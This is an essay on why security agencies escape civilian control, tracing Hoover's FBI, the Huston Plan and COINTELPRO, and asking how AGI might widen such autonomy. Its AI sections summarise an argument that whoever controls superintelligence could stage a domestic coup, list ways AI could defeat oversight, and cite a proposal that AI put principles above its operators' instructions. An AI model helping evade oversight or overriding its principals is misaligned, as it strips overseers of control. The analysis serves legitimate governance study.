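# Security agencies beyond civilian control, and how AGI could widen their autonomy

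## What civilian control of a security agency means, and why AGI might weaken it

A security agency is a state body that gathers secret intelligence or protects internal security, at home or abroad. Examples include the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in the United States, and Pakistan's Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI). In a democracy, elected leaders create such agencies, fund them and have the right to direct them, but they do not always control them in practice. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI for decades largely as he chose, and the ISI follows the army's direction rather than the prime minister's. Neither needed more sophisticated methods than files, telephones and informers to gain this independence.

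Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, might make such an agency less answerable to elected leaders. This is easy to imagine, but saying which part of civilian control would weaken is harder and requires a fairly exact definition of civilian control.

### Control, autonomy and misuse

Civilian control is the ability of elected leaders and their appointees to direct an agency, learn what it does and punish disobedience. Congress exercised it in 1974 by passing the Hughes-Ryan Act, which *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Johnson, 2003) describes as the first major law to tighten supervision of the CIA.

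Agency autonomy is an agency's freedom to act without the approval or knowledge of its civilian superiors, or against their wishes. For example, the CIA kept a stock of shellfish toxin for five years after President Nixon ordered such poisons destroyed. The stock was enough to kill thousands of people, according to the Senate history page *Church Committee Created*. Time magazine reported evidence from the Senate hearings that middle-level officials had deliberately ignored the order, but in the CIA's account, the people familiar with the project had the impression that the toxin was gone until a search of the agency's laboratory storage turned up about 11 grams of it. The first account describes defiance and the second something closer to carelessness, but in both, the president had no means of knowing that his order had not been carried out.

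Political misuse occurs when elected leaders use an agency for their own political ends. During the 1964 election campaign, President Lyndon Johnson had an aide ask the FBI to check the Senate staff of his rival, Barry Goldwater, and Time reported that the Bureau ran 15 names through its files. The FBI did what the president asked, so the episode was not a failure of his control over it.

An agency that escapes political control and one that politicians misuse can look exactly alike to the person under surveillance, which is one reason people confuse the two failures. They need different remedies, though, and a remedy for one can worsen the other. Born and Leigh's *Democratic Accountability of Intelligence Services* recommends that elected politicians supervise the agencies, so that these are not "accountable only to themselves", but also warns that politicians will be tempted to use an agency's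 files and bugging powers against their opponents. An agency is harder to misuse, but also harder to control, when the president cannot easily dismiss its director. Anything that makes an agency more obedient, including AI, makes it easier both to control and to misuse.

### The principal-agent problem

Leaders cannot do intelligence work themselves, so they delegate it to an agency that then knows more about the work than they do. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, where the principal (here, the leaders) gives the orders and the agent (the agency) carries them out. The article *Agency Theory*, on civil-military relations in Africa, illustrates it with a car mechanic, who both tells the owner what needs repairing and profits from the repair. A security agency is in a similar position when it advises on how serious a threat is, since a serious threat tends to bring it money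 and powers. It is also harder for leaders to get a second opinion than for a car owner, who can try another garage.

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, applied principal-agent theory to the armed forces. In Feaver's terms, which *Agency Theory* sets out, an agent that does what the principal wants is "working" and one that does not is "shirking". Even a service that energetically pursues its own goals is shirking if those are not the goals of its civilian superiors. Whether it works or shirks depends on whether it expects them to detect shirking and, if they do, to punish it. Feaver added the expectation of punishment because earlier principal-agent work had treated punishment as automatic, and between politicians and generals it often isn't.

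The simplest way to write this down is as a condition. The threat of punishment deters an agency from disobeying when

p × s > b

where p is the chance that superiors detect the disobedience, s is the sanction the agency then expects to suffer, and b is what it gains by disobeying. Suppose b is 10 and s is 50. (These numbers are illustrative and describe no real agency.) If p is 0.3, the expected cost of disobeying is 15, which is more than the gain, and the agency behaves. If p is 0.1, the expected cost is 5 and the agency goes ahead. The tipping point is at p = 0.2. Between the two cases nobody changed the law, the penalty or the character of the director. The superiors just became less likely to find out.

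Feaver's point about punishment concerns s, the sanction the agency expects if it is caught. If p stays at 0.3 but superiors who catch the agency would impose the full sanction only half the time, because they need its help or fear what is in its files, s falls to 25 and the expected cost to 7.5. Deterrence then fails even though detection is as good as before. It also fails if the gain b rises to 20, because a 0.3 chance of detection is then too low even with the full sanction.

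This model is crude, mainly because it treats an agency as a single calculating mind. Real agencies consist of thousands of people, many of whom follow the law because they think they should. Feaver allows for this by counting honour among the things a soldier wants, which makes disobedience less attractive. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, gives this sense of duty more weight. In passages that the European Court of Human Rights reproduced in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary*, the commission calls internal control the primary guarantee against abuse of power, provided that the staff hold to democratic values. In its view, outside controls are there mainly to support internal control.

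The commission also describes how each layer depends on the one below it. Ministers can control an agency only if its own managers control their subordinates, and parliament can hold the agency to account only if ministers control it, because parliament usually gets access to intelligence through the executive. So a legislature's p is seldom much better than the minister's. The commission makes an exception for expert bodies that have their own access to officials and files.

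### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a long disagreement among political scientists over whether legislatures keep control of the officials they delegate to. One camp assumes that officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, and concludes that delegating power means giving it up. The other points to the large amount of oversight that legislatures carry out and assumes that it is enough. For security agencies, the answer depends a good deal on the kind of oversight.

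McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two kinds. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, looking for violations and hoping that the prospect of inspection will discourage others. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress mostly waits. It sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups look into an agency's decisions, complain about them, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself. McCubbins and Schwartz found that Congress relied mainly on fire alarms, and they did not think this negligent. Patrolling is expensive, and it makes sense to go where somebody has already smelled smoke. (Later data that Johnson cites suggest that patrols have since become the more common form, at least in domestic policy.)

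Fire-alarm oversight depends on someone outside the agency who notices the harm, can tell who caused it and is free to complain. Farmers notice when a subsidy stops, but people whose phones the FBI is tapping won't notice if the tap is done properly. Grossman and Simon (2008) conclude in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* that Congress has few outsiders who could pull the alarm on an intelligence agency. They quote Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who called intelligence "a black box" that lacks the journalists, interest groups and academics who watch the rest of government. Graham contrasted this with the Walter Reed military hospital, where Washington Post reporters exposed the problems.

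Few interest groups work on intelligence. Zegart, in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, counted 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory and found that only 4 percent dealt with foreign policy of any sort, and fewer still with intelligence. Classification restrains even those with money at stake, because a company that makes spy satellites can't lobby for them openly, as the maker of a fighter plane can, and has to do it in private.

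Despite the secrecy, people inside the agency can still raise the alarm, and sometimes they do. Grossman and Simon's main example is the National Security Agency's monitoring of international calls and emails without warrants, which came under serious congressional scrutiny only after The New York Times revealed it in 2005. Exposure can be very effective. The Church Committee, the Senate panel that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, found that many illegal or abusive domestic operations ended only after Congress or the press had exposed them or threatened to. That finding is usually read, correctly, as a criticism of the control system, but it also means that a handful of employees willing to talk have provided much of the oversight that thousands of outsiders provide for other departments.

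Police patrols survive secrecy better, since a committee can question officials behind closed doors. But they depend on whether the overseers know what to look for. Overseers here are anyone with a duty to check an agency, including ministers, legislative committees, courts and inspectors general. According to Zegart, only 2 of the 535 members of the 111th Congress (2009 to 2011) had ever worked in an intelligence agency, and Graham estimated that learning the basics took half of a member's eight-year term on the Senate committee. Former Senator Mike DeWine said of intelligence officials, in a remark Grossman and Simon quote, "They answer your questions, but you have to ask the right questions."

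Some overseers prefer not to know what an agency is doing. Johnson reports that in 1973, when the CIA's director tried to brief Senator John Stennis on operations abroad, Stennis stopped him and said, "I don't want to know!" In such a case, p is low because of the principal's choice rather than any technology.

Oversight may work better than the record suggests, though. Zegart notes that officials sometimes drop a plan because they can imagine having to explain it at a hearing, a prospect some of them call "the threat of the green felt table". Outsiders can't distinguish this deterrence from a lack of oversight because it leaves no trace.

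### The argument from "The Manhattan Trap"

So far none of this involves AI. The best-known kind of argument that AI would upset the balance concerns something stronger than AGI: artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make it as part of a case against an American race to build ASI before China does. They take over the assumptions of the people who favour racing and try to show that these lead somewhere the racers would not want to go. The part about domestic power runs roughly as follows:

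1. The first state to build ASI gains a decisive military advantage over other states. Katzke and Futerman assume this without defending it, since it is the reason for racing.
2. A small number of people would control the system. The candidates they name are "the one company, project leader, or part of the US national security establishment".
3. A system that can overcome foreign powers gives its controllers a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country too.
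4. A successful coup therefore becomes far more likely, and liberal democracy survives only through the goodwill and competence of the few who control the ASI.

They add that a race makes this worse, because the project would have to be fast and secret, with little time for political oversight. As a safeguard, they propose an ASI that puts moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as one might want a soldier to refuse an illegal order.

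The first premise, that ASI would bring military dominance, is taken from elsewhere, so the conclusion holds only if that premise is true. Someone who doubts it has no reason yet to worry about a coup, but anyone who wants to race to ASI for the sake of military dominance has to accept the risk of a coup too.

The third premise deserves the most scrutiny. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, and no general used it to seize power in Washington. A bomb is not much use for governing a capital, and it takes many people to build, move and drop one. Katzke and Futerman make a point elsewhere in their paper that could answer this objection. Nuclear weapons need humans in the loop, whereas an ASI could act autonomously. A system that could disable a foreign army's communications could presumably do the same to the police at home, with far fewer people in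 a position to object. So the step from power abroad to power at home seems reasonable for the kind of ASI they describe, but only if nobody else in the country has anything comparable. This condition, where a small group has far more capable AI than those who should check it, is called exclusive access.

It is less clear that the argument works for AGI. Katzke and Futerman do not say that it does, and they chose ASI because it is the clearest case. They write that a state might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, and that other states could keep up if progress were gradual. Similarly, if AGI spreads within a country, congressional staff, courts and newspapers could get it too, and an agency's lead over its overseers might be small or short-lived.

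But an agency does not need a coup to run one forbidden programme. It only needs Congress not to find out, or to find out and do nothing. In the worked example above, a fall in p from 0.3 to 0.1 was enough, and a fairly modest AI advantage might cause that without anyone noticing. Feaver designed his model for this everyday kind of control and was doubtful about using it where coups are a real danger. A shorter version of the superintelligence argument, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), comes closer to the everyday problem. It lists "a government agency" among the possible controllers and raises the question of how Congress could meaningfully oversee such an agency, but only rhetorically.

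There is also evidence that new technology can help the principal. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, looked at the monitoring tools newly available to American civilian leaders, and expected more tacit bargaining with commanders as the military saw its autonomy disappearing. Presidents owned those tools. Whether AGI raises or lowers p probably depends largely on who has it and what they are allowed to use it on.

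AGI might weaken civilian control in four ways, each of which can be tested separately. First, if AI does the work of analysts and agents, there are fewer people to refuse an order or leak it. Second, an agency that can read everything it collects may learn enough about politicians to make them afraid to punish it. Third, inspectors may no longer be able to work out what an agency did if AI did much of it. Fourth, control may depend on whether the AI follows the agency's director, the elected leader or the law when they conflict, which could also affect whether AI can be used for a coup.

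## How J. Edgar Hoover's FBI became independent of its superiors

J. Edgar Hoover became acting director of the Bureau of Investigation, a branch of the US Justice Department, in May 1924 and permanent director that December. The Bureau took the name FBI in 1935, and Hoover ran it until his death in May 1972, under eight presidents. Throughout that time he reported to the Attorney General, the head of the Justice Department, who had the formal power to fire him. His superiors either gave him or let him keep most of what made him independent in practice.

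### Long tenure and loose orders

Hoover knew the FBI's work better than the people supervising it, and he outlasted them. Nicholas Katzenbach, Attorney General in the mid-1960s, told the Church Committee in 1975 that Hoover treated an activity as authorised if any Attorney General had ever approved it, in any circumstances (*Testimony of Nicholas deB. Katzenbach*). Sometimes, Katzenbach said, it was enough that an Attorney General had received a memorandum from which he might have guessed that the activity existed. Permissions therefore accumulated over the decades, and a new Attorney General inherited decisions that even his predecessor might not have known he was making.

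Until March 1965 the FBI planted hidden microphones without asking anyone, relying on its reading of an old memorandum from Herbert Brownell, Attorney General under President Eisenhower. Nicholas Katzenbach, who succeeded Robert Kennedy as Attorney General, thought this reading "extremely tenuous". He testified that neither he nor Kennedy knew the Bureau was using microphones until shortly before Kennedy resigned in September 1964, though he admitted that they probably should have worked it out from the FBI reports they received. Those reports called a microphone a "highly reliable informant", and a reader who did not know the code had no particular reason to ask about it.

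The FBI's orders were also loose. Presidents Roosevelt, Truman and Eisenhower all told it to investigate "subversive activities", but the Church Committee found that neither they nor their Attorneys General ever defined the term. The FBI had to decide for itself who was subversive and how to investigate them. At the start, Roosevelt also helped the FBI act independently of Congress by helping to keep this work from legislators. In hearings printed as the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1975), its chief counsel, Frederick Schwarz, read out a 1938 document from the exchanges between Hoover, the Attorney General and Roosevelt. It recommended expanding domestic intelligence "with the utmost degree of secrecy" and advised against seeking a new law, because that would draw attention to the work.

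Later attempts to supervise the work mostly failed. In 1949 Truman created an interdepartmental committee to coordinate domestic intelligence, but Hoover chaired it, and the Church Committee thought its main effect was to make him more powerful. In 1962 the job passed to the Justice Department's Internal Security Division, whose top two executives were former FBI officials. When the division told the FBI in the 1960s that it had too little evidence that one group under investigation had broken the law, the FBI kept investigating. Two years later an FBI official suggested it would be in the Bureau's interest "to put the Department on record again". The department gave its permission, although nothing significant about the group had changed, and the FBI did not ask for further instructions until 1973.

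### Reputation and a nominal superior

The historian Beverly Gage, author of the biography *G-Man* (2022), stresses in WBUR's *Understanding J. Edgar Hoover's America* (2022) how popular Hoover was, and adds that the things he did and stood for were popular too. By the 1960s he had been a national hero for 30 years or more. Katzenbach testified that without overwhelming proof of serious wrongdoing, no Attorney General could have expected to win a fight with Hoover in the eyes of the public, Congress or the president. Any such proof would have been in the FBI's own files, which outsiders could reach only with the FBI's cooperation.

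The staff were also unlikely to provide the proof. FBI agents had no civil service protection, so Hoover could demote, transfer or dismiss them as he liked. He discouraged Attorneys General from dealing directly with anyone at the Bureau except himself and his chief assistants, and he did not tolerate complaints that went over his head. Secrecy normally leaves only one of the fire alarms described in the previous section, employees who are willing to talk, and Hoover's control over his staff disabled it.

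Katzenbach said that Hoover did not want to be formally independent, and described his position as "having it both ways". An FBI that answered to nobody would have attracted suspicion. As part of the Justice Department, it had an Attorney General to take responsibility for its work and defend it against critics, while Hoover's reputation protected him from the Attorney General.

Hoover also defended keeping his superiors out with the reasonable argument that politicians should not run criminal investigations. Katzenbach accepted that Hoover's control of the Bureau protected it from a politically minded Attorney General. But the same argument also worked against an official who only wanted to know what the FBI was doing.

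Katzenbach's departure as Attorney General shows how unequal his relationship with Hoover was. In 1966 the Justice Department had to file papers in the Supreme Court about an FBI microphone in a criminal case, and Hoover tried to show that Attorneys General had known about such devices. After an angry correspondence, Katzenbach concluded that Hoover's resentment kept him from doing his job effectively. He moved to the State Department, while Hoover remained head of the FBI.

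This testimony warrants some caution, since Katzenbach was explaining to senators why he had missed serious abuses during his tenure. An Attorney General who tried could impose some limits on FBI surveillance. In 1965 Katzenbach himself began requiring approval for microphones and fresh authorisation every six months for wiretaps. His successor, Ramsey Clark, turned down repeated FBI requests for electronic surveillance in domestic intelligence cases.

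But the department usually deferred to the FBI. As early as 1940, according to the Church Committee, the FBI could fend off questions about its internal affairs by warning that the answers might leak. In 1972, the year Hoover died, the Attorney General was formally in charge of the FBI but said he did not know whether it had any guidelines for domestic intelligence. He was also unaware that it had a manual of instructions.

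### The White House and Congress

From Roosevelt's presidency onwards, Hoover often bypassed the Attorney General and dealt with the president directly. The information he sent could be valuable to a president. *The J. Edgar Hoover Official and Confidential File* (Theoharis and Schipper, 1990) lists more than a thousand pages from May to November 1945 on Thomas Corcoran, a lawyer who had been close to Roosevelt, and an associate. These pages include transcripts of telephone conversations and deal with politics in the Truman administration. A separate folder lists the wiretap summaries the FBI delivered to the White House. An Attorney General who wanted to discipline Hoover would have needed the backing of a president who was receiving material like this.

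The House Appropriations subcommittee that approved the FBI's budget had more leverage over the bureau than any other body in Congress. Its chairman in Hoover's later years, John Rooney, admired him. Hoover briefed the subcommittee every year, mostly off the record, and spoke openly. In 1958 he told members that the FBI had an "intensive program" to disrupt the Communist Party, part of what later became notorious as COINTELPRO. A senior FBI official who attended several of the briefings recalled that the members made "no critical comment". The Church Committee concluded that Hoover had apparently told this subcommittee more about such operations than he told the Justice Department or the White House.

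So it would be wrong to put Congress's failure down to ignorance alone. The members who controlled the money knew a fair amount and approved of it. (Hoover did sometimes tidy up the picture for them. He once insisted on suspending wiretaps before he testified so that he could report a low number, although the committee found no regular pattern of this.)

### What the files did

By 1960 the FBI's central records had more than 17 million index cards. Hoover also kept a separate set of papers in his own office, the Official and Confidential File, which his assistant Helen Gandy looked after. When he died it held 164 folders and about 17,700 pages. In the introduction to the published edition, the historian Athan Theoharis explains that Hoover wanted this file because the FBI indexed its ordinary files, so Congress could subpoena them and senior officials could ask to see them. Papers outside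 the index did not officially exist, and Hoover could have them destroyed without leaving a gap in the records.

The folders contain derogatory information on prominent people, including Eleanor Roosevelt, John F. Kennedy and Adlai Stevenson, twice the Democratic candidate for president. They also record that Hoover approved break-ins the FBI described as "clearly illegal".

Much of the documented use of FBI files was bureaucratic. In a name check, a government official asked the FBI to search its records for a person, as Johnson's aide did with Goldwater's Senate staff in 1964. Schwarz told the Church Committee that the FBI received millions of requests each year for intelligence on Americans. Most presumably had nothing to do with party politics. The FBI also sent presidents reports on politicians, as it did with the Corcoran summaries.

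The FBI approached members of Congress too. In January 1966 an FBI delegation visited the chairman of a Senate subcommittee that was investigating electronic surveillance. According to the FBI's own memorandum, he promised to "in no way embarrass the FBI" and agreed not to call its officials as witnesses. Rooney said on television in 1971 that the FBI had given him information about Martin Luther King, and replied "Why not?" when the interviewer asked whether that was proper.

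The popular story goes further. In The Washington Times's (2017) version, Hoover stayed in office so long because he kept blackmail files and was willing to use them against anyone who tried to curb him, including presidents. In a passage of *G-Man* quoted by The Washington Times (2022), Gage grants that Hoover was skilled at blackmail and intimidation but argues that nobody could have lasted 48 years "without support from both above and below". The newspaper thinks she dismisses the blackmail question too easily. The New Republic's *J. Edgar Hoover's Long Shadow* summarises her explanation as Hoover's talent for carrying out the wishes of more powerful men. According to NPR's *Biography traces public support for J. Edgar Hoover* (2022), she also shows that presidents, members of Congress and much of the public understood a lot of what he was doing and approved of it until almost the end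 of his life.

Theoharis's introduction gives a reason to be careful about ruling out blackmail, though it reaches no verdict. Hoover had a second office file, marked Personal and Confidential, which Gandy destroyed in the weeks after his death, on his earlier instructions. She testified that it was purely personal. Theoharis doubts this because eight folders that Hoover had moved out of it in late 1971 all concerned official business. One described how the FBI kept its authorisations of illegal break-ins out of the filing system, and another recorded efforts to get a Supreme Court justice's help with a case before the Court.

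Gage's explanation still seems the better one, because popularity and usefulness to presidents can explain most of Hoover's long career without any threats. But a file can protect its owner even if he never mentions it. The Church Committee counted Hoover's ability "to inspire apprehension" among the reasons the rest of government left the FBI alone. A politician who suspects that the director has damaging information about him may decide not to challenge him. In the previous section's model, this lowers s, the expected sanction, and it may leave no written record.

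### The Huston Plan

In the summer of 1970 Hoover used his position to oppose President Nixon, who wanted more surveillance. The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) gives the fullest account.

By then Hoover had become cautious. In 1966 he had ordered an end to "black bag jobs", the FBI's term for break-ins, and he had cut back on electronic surveillance. Colleagues said that Senate hearings on wiretapping had changed the public mood and that better security made burglars easier to catch. Hoover had also reached the compulsory retirement age of 70 in 1965, so his job now came up for renewal every year and a scandal could end it.

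Other agencies, which depended on the FBI for this kind of work inside the United States, were frustrated. In 1967, two leaders of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, went to see Hoover to ask him to bring back the old methods. The meeting was scheduled for 15 minutes but lasted two and a half hours, much of it about the gangsters of the 1930s. Hoover seemed to agree but changed his mind within days.

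President Nixon wanted better intelligence on student radicals and the antiwar movement, which his staff believed had foreign backing. The job went to a young White House lawyer, Tom Charles Huston. His main ally was William Sullivan, who ran domestic intelligence at the FBI and wanted to get rid of his own director's restrictions. Events then moved quickly:

- **June 5, 1970:** Nixon told the heads of the FBI, CIA, NSA and Defense Intelligence Agency to review the limits on intelligence collection. He made Hoover chairman.
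- **June 25:** The four directors signed a report setting out options. Hoover had first refused to sign, then settled for adding his objections as footnotes.
- **Early July:** Huston recommended that Nixon choose most of the strongest options, and told him that two of them, opening mail and breaking into buildings, were illegal.
- **July 14:** Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, informed Huston that the president had approved.
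- **July 23:** Huston sent the orders to the agencies.
- **July 27:** Nixon withdrew his approval.

The plan would have let the agencies monitor Americans' international communications, step up electronic surveillance of dissenters, open mail, break into homes and offices, and watch students more closely. It would also have set up a permanent interagency committee to evaluate domestic intelligence.

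In his footnotes, Hoover objected to opening mail because it was "clearly illegal" and because word would probably reach the press. He also opposed break-ins, new campus informants and the permanent committee, which would have intruded on the FBI's territory. But he was willing to let the other agencies seek the Attorney General's permission for electronic surveillance and carry it out themselves.

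In private, Hoover seems to have cared less about the law. Sullivan recalled him saying that he did not oppose continuing the burglaries and mail opening if somebody above him approved them, but that "I'm not going to accept the responsibility myself anymore". Sullivan was a poor witness in some ways, since he was working against Hoover while writing him memoranda that pretended to take his side. But Hoover made much the same point in a later letter to the Attorney General, John Mitchell. He restated his opposition but said that the FBI was prepared to carry out the plan at Mitchell's direction, and would ask for specific authorisation in individual cases.

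Hoover therefore never refused an order. When Huston's instructions arrived he went straight to Mitchell, who had heard nothing about the plan and was angry that the White House had gone around him. Hoover, who had spent decades bypassing Attorneys General, now found one very useful. Mitchell told Nixon that the risk of exposure outweighed the likely benefit, and Nixon gave way that day. It was 13 days after he had approved the plan and only four after the orders went out. (In opening the hearings published as the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), Senator Frank Church said that the plan lasted five days, a figure that works only if the count starts from the orders.)

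Huston was furious. "At some point Hoover has to be told who is President," he wrote to Haldeman on August 5. Haldeman did nothing, and within days Huston lost responsibility for intelligence. Huston thought Hoover had succeeded largely because Mitchell supported him. Sullivan pointed to Hoover's files and his long friendship with Nixon, who owed part of his reputation as an anti-communist to Hoover.

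In this case, Hoover's autonomy was a barrier to political misuse, because it let him stop a president from ordering crimes. A more obedient director would have started the burglaries in July. Huston himself later saw the danger in his proposal. He told the committee that people with such powers might begin by watching bombers, move on to peaceful picketers, and end up watching anyone with a rival candidate's bumper sticker.

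The barrier protected the FBI more than the public. Hoover had objected to loosening the rules on campus informants, but that autumn the FBI lowered the informants' minimum age from 21 to 18 on its own authority. It also opened about 4,000 new cases on black student groups and 6,500 on members of Students for a Democratic Society, a left-wing student organisation. The FBI official who testified about these cases did not believe anyone had told the president.

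The other agencies paid little attention when Nixon withdrew his approval. The CIA kept opening mail, and the NSA's list of Americans whose messages it selected kept growing until 1973. The Church Committee found that the CIA had been opening mail since 1953, even though the report of June 25 had told Nixon that the practice had stopped. Huston testified that in 1970 he had known about neither the mail opening nor COINTELPRO, and said, "In retrospect we look like damned fools."

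## How COINTELPRO was run and hidden from 1956 to 1971

COINTELPRO had been running for 14 years when Tom Charles Huston, who had not heard of it, drew up his plan in 1970. The name is short for "counterintelligence program", which normally means work against foreign spies, but this operation was meant to damage its targets, who were mostly American citizens and their organisations. FBI agents tried to get teachers dismissed, wrote poison-pen letters to husbands and wives, and spread rumours that activists were police informers. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), a staff report based on more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents, classes this as covert action, meaning secret activity intended to influence political choices and social values. The operation went well beyond surveillance but relied on it to find weaknesses that agents could exploit, such as a troubled marriage.

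### The five programmes

The FBI had harassed the Communist Party for years, but only when a local office saw an opportunity. In August 1956, Hoover approved a formal programme coordinated from headquarters, and four more programmes followed.

| FBI's title | Dates | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Communist Party, USA | 1956–71 | Party members and, from 1960, people and groups the FBI thought the party influenced |
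| Socialist Workers Party | 1961–69 | A small Trotskyist party and people who sponsored antiwar marches with it |
| White Hate Groups | 1964–71 | 17 Ku Klux Klan organisations and nine others, including the American Nazi Party |
| Black Nationalist-Hate Groups | 1967–71 | The Nation of Islam, the Black Panther Party and also nonviolent civil rights groups |
| New Left | 1968–71 | Student and antiwar groups; the FBI never defined the term |

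(The staff report gives October 1968 as the start of the New Left programme, but the FBI memoranda it cites show the work under way in May.)

FBI witnesses said the Bureau started each programme because it faced a threat, was under pressure to act, and lacked adequate legal means. For the Communist Party, they blamed Supreme Court decisions that had made it nearly impossible to prosecute members under the Smith Act, a 1940 law against advocating the violent overthrow of the government. But the Court issued those decisions in 1957, after the programme had started, so the witnesses may have had another case in mind. Their explanation fits the Klan programme better, because few federal laws could be used against Klansmen and local police often would not cooperate. FBI officials thought the Klan programme was highly effective, and agents mostly kept to the groups named at the start.

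The explanation is weakest for the Socialist Workers Party, which the FBI conceded had never engaged in organised violence. In the letter that opened the programme, the FBI complained that the party ran candidates for public office and took up causes such as racial integration in the South. When the committee's staff asked why the FBI had targeted the party, the head of the COINTELPRO unit replied, "I do not think that the Bureau discriminates against subversive organizations."

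Over the 15 years, FBI offices proposed 3,247 actions and headquarters approved 2,370 of them, or 73 percent. Of those approved, 1,388 were against the Communist Party and 45 were against the Socialist Workers Party. Offices did not carry out every approved action. For example, they never set up a fake chapter of a left-wing youth club that would have consisted entirely of informers and invented people. The Church Committee also learned of operations outside the five programmes, including 37 actions against groups seeking independence for Puerto Rico.

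About 28 percent of the approved actions set members of a group against each other or turned possible allies into enemies. Roughly as many spread propaganda. In 1968 the Chicago office filled in 217 forms offering housing to antiwar demonstrators, using invented names and addresses, and visitors made long journeys looking for the homes. In 1970 the St Louis office wrote anonymously to the husband of a woman active in peace and civil rights groups, suggesting that she was unfaithful. Its informants did not know whether this was true. Four months later the office reported the couple's separation to headquarters as a "tangible result".

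### From proposal to report

Field offices had to send proposals to headquarters for approval before acting. A supervisor in the section responsible for the programme recommended for or against each proposal and sent it up the hierarchy. Approval had to come from the assistant director in charge of domestic intelligence or someone more senior, and many proposals went on to Hoover. Field offices then carried out the approved actions and reported any results, usually every 90 days.

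The Church Committee's *The FBI's Covert Action Program to Destroy the Black Panther Party* traces one letter through these stages. The letter concerned the Black Panther Party, a revolutionary black organisation that was eventually the target of 233 of the 295 approved actions in the Black Nationalist programme. In December 1968 the FBI's Chicago office learned that Jeff Fort, leader of a heavily armed street gang called the Blackstone Rangers, was resisting the Panthers' overtures. The office proposed an anonymous letter telling Fort that local Panther leaders had been belittling him. Fort had already promised to "take care of" whoever was responsible, and the office hoped for "some form of retribution".

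Around December 18, a Ranger reportedly shot a Panther. That evening some 30 Panthers visited the Rangers' headquarters. Fort had men parade with shotguns and machine guns, and then the two sides discussed a merger. Each wanted to absorb the other, and by the end of the month they had fallen out.

In January 1969 the Chicago office sent headquarters a new draft letter to Fort, signed "A black brother you don't know". It said that the Panthers blamed him for blocking them and that "there's supposed to be a hit out for you". In its covering memorandum, the office explained that the letter might lead Fort to retaliate against the Panthers or "lead to reprisals against its leadership". The office had considered sending the Panthers a similar letter but decided against it, mainly because it thought them less prone to violence than the Rangers.

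Hoover authorised the letter on January 30, 1969, and the FBI sent it. The Church Committee found no evidence linking the letter to later clashes. Bobby Rush, then a Panther leader in Chicago, told the committee's staff that an FBI informant had provoked a confrontation with the Rangers that April by insisting that the Panthers avenge a shooting, but the staff could not confirm his account.

Headquarters told field offices to credit an action with an outcome when they were unsure whether it had caused it. Even so, the offices reported results for only 527, or 22 percent, of the approved actions. A good result often earned the office or agent a letter of commendation or a bonus, which gave agents a reason to exaggerate.

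James Adams, a senior official in the FBI's Intelligence Division, told the committee that none of the programmes had "contemplated violence" and that headquarters had turned down actions that might harm someone. In February 1971, headquarters did reject a plan to label an imprisoned Panther an informer, because the label might get him killed, but a month later it approved two similar proposals. It also vetoed a threatening letter to another Panther leader because the threat might amount to extortion and embarrass the Bureau.

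Headquarters controlled COINTELPRO firmly, but used that control to protect the FBI and keep the work going. Mark Felt, who had run the Inspection Division, agreed that inspectors checked whether the programme was effective, not whether it was proper. The Venice Commission's argument that internal control is the best guarantee against abuse, described in the first section, depends on managers wanting to prevent abuse, but the FBI's managers were approving it.

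### The summary that reached the Justice Department

In January 1974 Attorney General William Saxbe asked Henry Petersen, an assistant attorney general, to form a committee to study COINTELPRO. Its Justice Department lawyers worked from summaries written by the FBI rather than from the files themselves. The FBI left out the targets' identities but let the lawyers check a sample of the summaries against the originals. The Church Committee called the summaries "often extremely misleading" and compared the one for the Blackstone Rangers letter with the original memorandum.

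| | Memorandum, January 1969 | Summary for the Petersen committee |
|---|---|---|
| The Rangers | Given to "shooting, and the like" | "a black extremist organization" |
| The letter | The Panthers blame Fort and may have ordered his killing | The Panthers blame Fort for "blocking their programs" |
| The purpose | More animosity and possible reprisals against Panther leaders | To "drive a wedge" between the groups |

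A lawyer who saw only the summary would have had no reason to think anyone's life was at risk. Petersen's committee concluded that COINTELPRO's interference with free speech and association had been "insubstantial" and advised against a criminal investigation.

The FBI also twice told Petersen's committee that it had no documents showing anyone outside the Bureau had known about COINTELPRO, then found some just as the committee's report was going to press. Since these documents supported the FBI's defence, the delay may have resulted from a poor search rather than a wish to hide them.

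### What outsiders were told

The FBI did not claim that anyone outside the Bureau had authorised three of the five programmes, those against the Socialist Workers Party, Black Nationalists and the New Left. When it opened the Black Nationalist programme by letter in August 1967, it told field offices that "under no circumstances" should they reveal the programme's existence outside the Bureau. Agents wrote anonymous letters on stationery from ordinary shops and gave material only to journalists they trusted not to reveal the source.

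The FBI disclosed more about its Communist Party programme than about the others. In May 1958 Hoover wrote to Attorney General William Rogers and to an aide to President Eisenhower that the Bureau had begun a programme "to promote disruption" within the party, using informants and anonymous mailings. He repeated much of this in a briefing paper for a Cabinet meeting that November. The FBI's records contain no reply to the letters and no reaction from the Cabinet. Hoover was also explicit with the House subcommittee that approved his budget, as the previous section described. His briefing papers for it referred to "psychological warfare" and to getting hall owners to cancel Communist meetings at the last minute.

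Hoover told the Kennedy administration less. In January 1961, shortly before Robert Kennedy became Attorney General, Hoover sent him a five-page memorandum on the Communist Party, with copies to two other incoming officials. One section referred to a "carefully planned program of counterattack", but the only methods it disclosed were using informants and exposing Communists in other organisations. That July, when Hoover answered a formal White House request for a report on internal security programmes, he described the FBI's investigations but left out its disruption operations.

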